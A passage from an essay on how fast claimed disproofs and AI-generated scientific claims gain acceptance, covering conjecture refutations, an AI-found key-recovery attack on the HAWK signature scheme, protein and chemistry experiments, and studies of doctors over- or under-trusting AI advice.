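| Bunkbed conjecture | 2024 | Intuition favoured it | Written argument | Not dated | Not dated |
| Unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | Perhaps most experts believed it | Written argument | Before the announcement | At the announcement |
| Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | July 2026 | Leaned towards false | Explicit object | Hours | About a day |
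| Connes's rigidity conjecture | August 2026 | Specialists thought it too broad | Written argument and formal proof | A separate proof already existed in draft | Still disputed in September |
| ω = 2 | November 2026 | "Extreme confidence" among some | 111-page argument and formal proof | None found after six days | Too early to say |

The Jacobian formula fits the claim best. Specialists endorsed the unit distance and chess results immediately, although neither was an explicit object, which seems to contradict the claim. But in each case a specialist had examined the evidence before the public saw it, so these acceptance times aren't comparable with the others.

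The order of two cases can depend on which event is used to mark acceptance. Measured by magazine articles, Gardam's explicit counterexample to the unit conjecture was accepted faster than the Connes embedding refutation. By April 2021, two months after Gardam's talk, Quanta Magazine was quoting specialists who treated the unit conjecture as false, while the article used to date the Connes embedding refutation came after three months. The unit conjecture looks slower, at nine months, only when its acceptance is dated by journal publication.

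### Other reasons for a fast or slow reception

A simple model shows why ease of checking is hard to separate from other causes. Suppose 10,000 people can check a formula, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it in any given hour. We should expect ten checks in the first hour. Now suppose only 20 people can check a long proof, and each has a 1% chance of finishing in any given week. The average wait for the first check is about five and a half weeks. If the result is famous enough to raise that 1% to 10%, the wait falls to just over a week, although the proof is no easier to check.

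The conjecture's fame probably sped up acceptance of the Jacobian formula. Roytburg reports that the announcement had more than 20 million views within two days. Few mathematical results get that much attention, and an equally short formula refuting an obscure conjecture might go unread for months.

The number of qualified readers mattered most for the Connes embedding conjecture. Most of the people who cared about it could not read the proof. Paulsen thought the field would have been closer to understanding the result if more operator algebraists had followed the computer scientists' work in the preceding years.

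Tools have also improved. When Haselgrove refuted Pólya's conjecture in 1958, few people had access to a computer that could repeat the work. Today a proof assistant can check 17 million lines in an afternoon, so an argument that nobody could have checked then may now be easy to check. Better tools are therefore only partly a rival explanation, since they also make checking easier. Old explicit counterexamples help to separate the effect of better tools from that of easier checking. Anyone with pencil and paper could have checked Lander and Parkin's sum of fifth powers in 1966, or Gardam's multiplication in 1940 if someone had found it then.

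The announcer's reputation could speed or slow acceptance. Roycroft's article described BELLE as the computer world champion and Thompson as the designer of the UNIX operating system, which presumably made readers more willing to believe a result they couldn't reproduce. Gardam was a postdoctoral researcher without that kind of fame, but anyone who doubted the claim could check it by doing the multiplication.

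Selection bias is the hardest problem to correct. The table contains cases that people remember, and they remember refutations that succeeded. A correct 300-page refutation that no one has finished reading would be missing, which makes acceptance of long arguments look faster than it is. False refutations are missing too. The Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed two checkers on the day it appeared and lasted three days, so anyone measuring acceptance after 24 hours might have counted it as a success.

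### What ten cases can show

Comparing similar cases removes some of these differences. The refutations of the Connes embedding and unit conjectures appeared 13 months apart, had human authors, and concerned abstract algebra. The Jacobian formula and the lower bound on ω came from AI companies four months apart. In both pairs, the result that was easier to check seems to have gained acceptance sooner.

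If ease of checking made no difference, two pairs would both come out this way one time in four, and five pairs would all do so one time in 32, or about 3%. These figures hold only if whoever chose the pairs didn't know the outcomes, which isn't true here.

OpenAI's October release offers a better test because OpenAI announced all 722 manuscripts in the same month, and most concern little-known problems. Researchers could draw a random sample, estimate how long each result should take to check, and record when an outsider first confirms or rejects it. They would have to follow the failures as well as the successes.

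The existing cases suggest that explicit counterexamples can be confirmed within hours, while long arguments usually take longer. A lack of confirmation is therefore stronger evidence against a claim that is easy to check. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being right. If it is a short, famous formula, a correct version might have a 99% chance of public confirmation within a week, so a week without confirmation would lower the claim's probability to about 1%. If it is a long proof, a correct version might have only a 2% chance of confirmation in that time, so the probability would fall only to 49.5%.

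### Why people want to check for themselves

Two philosophers' accounts of proof help explain why ease of checking should matter, although neither philosopher was trying to predict acceptance times.

In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that our knowledge of the four-colour theorem is empirical. He held that a mathematician should be able to look over a whole proof and see that it works, and nobody can do this for Appel and Haken's proof. If he was right, we should expect confidence to grow as it does with experiments, when other people repeat the work on other equipment. That is roughly what happened with Pólya's conjecture.

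In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Kenny Easwaran (2009) calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. He uses this idea to answer the philosopher Don Fallis's puzzle about why mathematicians accept long proofs that may well contain errors, yet reject probabilistic proofs whose chance of error is tiny.

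One such probabilistic method tests whether a large number is prime. If it isn't, at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers can be used to show this with a quick calculation. The chance that fifteen randomly chosen numbers would all fail to show it is less than one in a billion. But a dishonest author could deliberately publish fifteen numbers that don't show it. Readers have to trust that the author chose the numbers at random, so the proof isn't transferable.

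Jackson (2009) disagrees with Easwaran, arguing in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that randomised arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. Easwaran had considered the reply that readers can run the test with their own random numbers, and answered that they would then have a different proof from the author's. That difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the number is prime. Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the benefits of transferability don't explain why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

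Easwaran treats computer proofs as a borderline case. A reader can inspect the program and run it again, but still depends on a machine for the intermediate steps. Easwaran sees the same uncertainty in how the *Annals* treated Hales's proof. By his account, the journal eventually accepted only the part that didn't involve a computer.

Transferability also depends on who is reading. Anyone who can follow the rules for combining terms can check Gardam's multiplication. Experts in quantum computation can check the proof refuting the Connes embedding conjecture, but an operator algebraist has to learn a new field or rely on those experts' testimony. Easwaran expects mathematicians to rely on testimony for results outside their specialty but to avoid it in the core of their own work. That would explain why operator algebraists accepted the refutation but still organised seminars on the proof.

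### Acceptance without understanding

Specialists can be sure that a belief is false before they know why. Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. By that standard, checking the Jacobian formula provides almost no understanding. Explanations took only a little longer. According to Gao, Gallagher produced an infinite family of counterexamples a day after the announcement, and Speyer gave a geometric explanation, based on the tangent lines of a plane curve, three days after that. Van den Essen's elementary derivation is dated 12 September, 55 days after the announcement.

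In the chess ending, understanding lagged further behind. Roycroft could describe what the bishops achieve in each phase, but one phase took about 23 moves that appeared in no book, with play of "excruciating slowness and mystery".

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that human understanding is the real product of mathematics and theorems and refutations are only its residue. A refutation may be enough for a researcher deciding whether to abandon a conjecture, but finding out what else is false usually requires understanding too. The proof that refuted the Connes embedding conjecture did not identify any specific family of infinite grids that defies approximation. Mathematicians had neglected several other conjectures because they would have followed from the Connes conjecture, so the refutation left them open with little work done on them.

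The first counterexamples to the unit conjecture also left a case open, that of the complex numbers. Gardam's counterexample used the simplest possible number system, and Murray's used one for each prime. The complex case stayed open until December 2023, almost three years after the original talk, when *Non-trivial units of complex group rings* (Gardam, 2023) showed that the conjecture is false there too.

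## Weighing machine claims where no proof is possible

A proof eventually settled even the last case of the unit conjecture, but most beliefs outside mathematics will never be proved. Nobody can prove that a medicine will help a particular patient, and cryptographers don't know how to prove that a practical encryption scheme is secure. When an AI system disagrees with specialists on such a question, a researcher has to find a prediction on which they differ and test it. The test might be a program that runs for a few hours, a laboratory experiment, or a study that follows patients for years.

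### Running the attack on HAWK

A digital signature shows who wrote a message. The author signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The scheme fails if an outsider can work out a usable secret key from the public one.

HAWK was a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers, designed by a team that included researchers at Leiden University. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Specialists believed it was secure because the best attack they knew was far too slow.

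On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a faster attack on HAWK. HAWK's secret key is hidden in a lattice, and Daniël van Gent and HAWK co-designer Ludo Pulles had earlier shown that an extra symmetry of this lattice would roughly halve the dimension an attacker has to search. They didn't know how to find one for HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One of its agents had rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work. The person supervising the agents was not a lattice specialist.

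A reader can check the attack without understanding the symmetry. The published program takes a public key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, and produces a working secret key. According to The Hacker News (2026), this takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program then signs a message with the recovered key and passes the signature to NIST's reference software, which would reject it if the attack didn't work.

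The larger versions, which NIST was considering for actual use, remain impractical to attack. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate the new cost for these, and Anthropic gives the figures for HAWK-256:

| Version | Operations needed before | Operations needed now | Reduction in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 28% |
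| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 37% |

The attack roughly halved the size of the hardest lattice problem that an attacker has to solve. Anthropic described this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but none of these exponents fell by half. The test run directly confirms only the first row. The other two rows depend on a mathematical argument and a model of the computation required.

The smaller reduction was still enough to end HAWK's candidacy. HAWK's main attraction was efficiency, and its designers said that straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive. They withdrew it on 29 July, one day after the announcement, but had been able to study the attack since June, when Anthropic shared it with them.

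The experts' belief had also been weaker than two years of review might suggest. In May, NIST had written that known techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number systems HAWK uses, and asked for more research on that point. New schemes sometimes fail late in the process. Anthropic gives the example of SIKE, an earlier candidate that researchers broke in an hour on a laptop. The prior probability of a serious undiscovered weakness in HAWK was therefore well above the 3% suggested earlier for the experts being wrong about P≠NP.

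### A false attack and an attack nobody can run

Five weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Nelson, Limbrey and two colleagues (2026) had described what would have been a much more damaging attack. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, they argued that it could recover the key in polynomial time, meaning that the work would grow only as a fixed power of the key size. Their argument relied on four unproved assumptions that they considered "very plausible", and they were careful not to claim that HAWK was broken.

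Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes testing this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Over 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts, Saarinen and the models built the main parts of the attack and tried them on toy versions of HAWK. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded. At size 16, none of 51 did, but that is too few attempts to conclude much, since even the success rate at size 8 would have produced only about 0.35 successes.

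The class number, which is related to the number of attempts the attack needs, was more revealing. If the number of attempts grew as the cube of the size, as the paper implied, doubling the size would multiply the attempts by about eight. When the size doubled, the typical class number rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of about 361. One doubling can't establish the general growth rate, but it showed Saarinen where to look, and the fault was in the fourth assumption. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the mistake on 30 June, five days after posting the paper.

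People made the claim that failed, and a machine made the one that held up. In both cases, running the attacks soon showed whether the claim held up, regardless of who had made it.

Anthropic's other result from July shows how much harder checking is when nobody can run the attack. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. Claude found a way to make an existing attack on a weakened, seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under a single key, so no one will ever carry it out. Anthropic instead ran a complete attack on a miniature cipher and measured parts of the real one. Claude developed the idea in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

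In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls verification of the HAWK attack "extremely easy" but is unsure how real the AES speedup is. Readers should give the two claims different probabilities, even though they came from the same model on the same day.

In its first runs on AES, Claude repeated the accepted view, as it did in its reply to Cook about the Jacobian conjecture. It reported finding nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new.

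### A protein that four AI tools got wrong

Laboratory claims take longer to test. One well-documented disagreement concerns the shape of a protein, a chain of small units called amino acids that folds in water. Some amino acids can carry an electric charge. Moving a charge from water into the protein's oily interior usually takes a lot of energy, so biochemists expect these amino acids to stay near the surface. The rule has exceptions, but a prediction that breaks it needs a good reason.

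In *Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?*, George Makhatadze of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute compared laboratory measurements of a protein variant with the structures predicted by AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold. The variant was a version of the protein U1A with four amino acids replaced by ones that can carry a charge. All four models predicted almost the same shape as the original protein, with two of the new amino acids completely buried in its interior.

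The measurements contradicted the AI tools' predictions. The variant contained at least twice as much helix (a common spiral shape) as the original, and its molecules joined in threes instead of staying single. The amount of helix is the better evidence against the predictions, because three molecules could in principle join without changing shape. This case also shows that a test can distinguish between two answers without revealing the whole truth. If the AI tools had been right, the amount of helix would have stayed about the same, so measuring it was enough to test the predictions without finding the position of every atom.

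The agreement between the four tools was weak evidence that they were right, because they had all learned from overlapping records of natural proteins, which contain few examples like this one. RPI (2026) reports that every tool's confidence scores also overstated its accuracy. Makhatadze advises checking such predictions with physics-based simulations. We can't estimate how often the tools are wrong in general from one accidental variant, but it is a good reason to distrust them on proteins with unusual charges.

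### Experiments that favoured the machine

Another experiment contradicted specialists on dusty plasma, an electrified gas containing small charged particles. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, trained a neural network on the recorded paths of such particles to work out the forces between them. The results clearly differed from common theoretical assumptions. For example, physicists had assumed that a particle's charge is proportional to its radius, but Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) explains that the relationship also depends on the plasma's density and temperature. As a check, the team used the model to calculate the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the answers agreed.

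This evidence differs from a prediction tested afterwards, because the network learned from the measurements that contradicted the theory. The main risk is that the network fitted some peculiarity of one apparatus. Repeating the analysis on another laboratory's plasma would test that.

In 2026, before the experiment was run, GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO to improve Chan–Lam coupling. This reaction joins carbon to nitrogen and often gives poor yields with one important family of drug ingredients. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that an automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the combinations by hand, and 11 improved. If TEMPO made no difference and each combination's yield was equally likely to go up or down, 11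 or more would improve only about 3% of the time.

The suggestion surprised chemists because they hadn't considered TEMPO as a general way to raise the yield, but it didn't contradict anything they firmly believed. sjastrzebski, who led the project at the company Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model predicted TEMPO would be useful mainly for studying how the reaction works, and would probably have ranked it low if experiments had been scarce. The success is stronger evidence for the value of plentiful testing than for the model's judgement. People had also picked four proposals from thousands, and the laboratory disproved one of those four.

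In a smaller test, Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, chose two existing drugs that might reduce scarring of the liver, and Google's AI system Co-Scientist chose three. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that two of the AI's three worked on human liver cells and neither of Peltz's did. But if the five drugs had been divided at random between Peltz and the AI, both effective drugs would have been among the AI's three 30% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the system chooses better than Peltz, though the evidence that the two drugs work on these cells doesn't depend on that comparison.

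*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that the team tested 25 drugs, and that three already known to reduce scarring did so again. Those three results showed that the cells could respond to a drug, which made the failure of Peltz's choices informative.

### How much one experiment should count

A typical experiment is a weaker check than a calculation. Suppose it detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16, compared with 1,000 for the strong mathematical check in the earlier example, and would raise a claim's probability from 5% to 46%. A second positive experiment would raise it to 93%, but only if its errors were independent of the first's, which usually requires a different laboratory.

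A model's confidence is a poor substitute for an experiment. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models and human experts to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Their overall accuracy was similar, but the models were right only about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence and considered the result predictable. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought nobody could answer without an experiment to about 80% on those they thought predictable. It therefore helps to ask a specialist whether anyone could know the answer in advance. If the specialist says no, their disagreement with the machine shouldn't count for much.

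Models may also be biased towards certain kinds of claim. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared hypotheses written by models with those in scientists' papers. Every model was much less likely than the scientists to propose that an expected effect was absent. A researcher who collects a model's ideas will therefore get many new effects to look for and few suggestions that an accepted effect doesn't exist.

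Existing data can sometimes eliminate a claim before anyone pays for an experiment. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three radiation biology hypotheses from an AI system called KOSMOS by comparing each reported pattern with what randomly chosen genes would produce. One hypothesis was well supported, and another was plausible but uncertain. The third, which predicted cells' responses no better than randomly chosen genes did, was false.

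### Claims that take years to settle

Medical disagreements are often the slowest to resolve. Suppose an AI system recommends a non-standard treatment that would reduce deaths within five years from 10% to 9%. A trial would need roughly 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would have to follow them for five years.

Testing for an earlier sign of benefit can be much quicker. If the new treatment cut the share of patients with some warning sign from 50% to 30%, about 90 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But the sign may not predict the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs did so, but a large trial then found that patients taking them were more likely to die.

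The studies of medical reversals showed that doctors' standard practice is sometimes wrong, so it can't serve as an answer key. If researchers grade a medical AI system against the judgement of a panel of specialists, every disagreement counts as the system's error. Such a study can show how well the system imitates specialists, but not whether it is better than them. Cases with a later biopsy result or a confirmed diagnosis are more useful.

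Most studies of doctors working with AI use written cases whose answers are already known. These studies can show what doctors do when the AI disagrees with them, but not whether patients live longer.

### Too little trust

Experiments on rejecting machine advice are older than language models. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people earn money by betting on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well students would do on a business course. People who had first watched the model make forecasts and seen its mistakes were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

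People don't always start out suspicious of algorithms, however. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore measured how far people move towards advice. Someone who guesses that a stranger weighs 80 kilograms, hears 70, and changes the guess to 76 has moved 40% of the way. In one experiment, people moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought the same advice came from other people. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

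In a study of 180 radiologists, first released in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that access to an AI system's predictions didn't improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the system was better than most of them at reading chest X-rays. Confident predictions improved their accuracy, but uncertain ones reduced it. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own readings. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both were often based on the same features of the image.

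In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it often didn't use its better answers.

People who do poorly with an AI system's help don't always distrust it. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios in 2025. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. Many people had left out details that the model needed, which can lead to a poor answer even when the user trusts the model.

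A different arrangement helped doctors more. In 2025, Selin Everett led a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a language model each gave an opinion, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians using ordinary resources scored 75%, those who answered before seeing the model's opinion scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. The model alone scored 90%.

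### Too much trust

The same habit of listening to a machine does harm when the machine is wrong. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors saw the original suggestions, and the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a course that covered how to assess AI output critically, and they could use other sources or ignore the suggestions. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 23 points.

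Emely Rosbach and colleagues measured changes of mind more directly in an experiment published in 2025. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. The advice improved accuracy overall, but the team also found a 7% rate of "automation bias", in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

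Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models, and that longer explanations made people more confident in answers even when those answers were no more accurate.

How often someone follows a machine doesn't show whether they trust it too much or too little. The invented figures below describe 100 disagreements between a machine and a doctor over yes-or-no questions. The machine is right in 60 of them and the doctor in the other 40.

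| Doctor's habit | Changes when the machine is right | Changes when it is wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always changes | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Changes half the time, at random | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Changes half the time, after checking | 45 | 5 | 80 |

The last two doctors change their answers equally often, but one does much better. Telling doctors to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would move them between the first three rows. To reach the fourth row, they need a way to tell which disagreements the machine is right about.

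### What to do with a disagreement

A researcher can write down their own answer, with a rough probability and a reason, before looking at the machine's. Everett's trial gives no sign that this makes the final answer more accurate. But without a record, people can't find out later whether the machine tends to correct their mistakes or replace their correct answers with wrong ones, and they may remember having agreed with it all along.

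Next comes the machine's record in cases where it disagreed with specialists. Its overall accuracy can be misleading, because most of that comes from easy cases where everyone agrees. For yes-or-no questions, the two can be linked. Whenever the machine and the specialists disagree, exactly one of them is right, and cases where they agree add equally to both scores. So:

machine's share of correct disagreements = 1/2 + (machine's accuracy − specialists' accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate)

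Suppose the machine is right 92% of the time and the specialists 90%. If they disagree in 10% of cases, the machine is right in 60% of the disagreements. If they disagree in only 4%, it is right in 75% of them. With more than two possible answers, both may be wrong when they disagree, and this calculation no longer applies.

A small record should carry little weight. A machine that was right in 12 of 20 disagreements could easily have a long-run accuracy in such cases anywhere from 36% to 81%. The direction of the disagreement also matters. A system that finds cancers doctors miss may also raise many false alarms, so its accuracy when it classifies a growth as cancer and the doctor considers it harmless may be quite different from its accuracy in the reverse case.

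The best records come from predictions made before anyone could look up the answer. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) collects experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and hides each result until the system has committed to a prediction. A laboratory can do the same on a small scale by saving a model's dated predictions before the laboratory's experiments finish.

The researcher then lists what each answer predicts and looks for the easiest observation on which the predictions differ. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this as designing a procedure whose possible outcomes discriminate between a hypothesis and its alternatives. For HAWK, the test was an attack on a small version, and for Makhatadze's protein it was the amount of helix. It also helps to decide beforehand what a failure would mean, since a bad reagent or a broken instrument can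 give the same result as a false hypothesis. Including a sample with a known result, like the three established drugs in the liver experiment, helps to tell these causes apart.

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless but an AI system classifies it as melanoma, a skin cancer, and the system has been right in only 10% of such disagreements. The dermatologist is probably right, but the mole should still be removed, because a missed melanoma can kill, while removal takes a few minutes and a pathologist can usually examine the mole within days or weeks. If they disagreed about which of two drugs helps patients live longer, there might be no such quick test. The doctor would then normally keep to the standard treatment or offer the patient a place in a trial comparing the two drugs.
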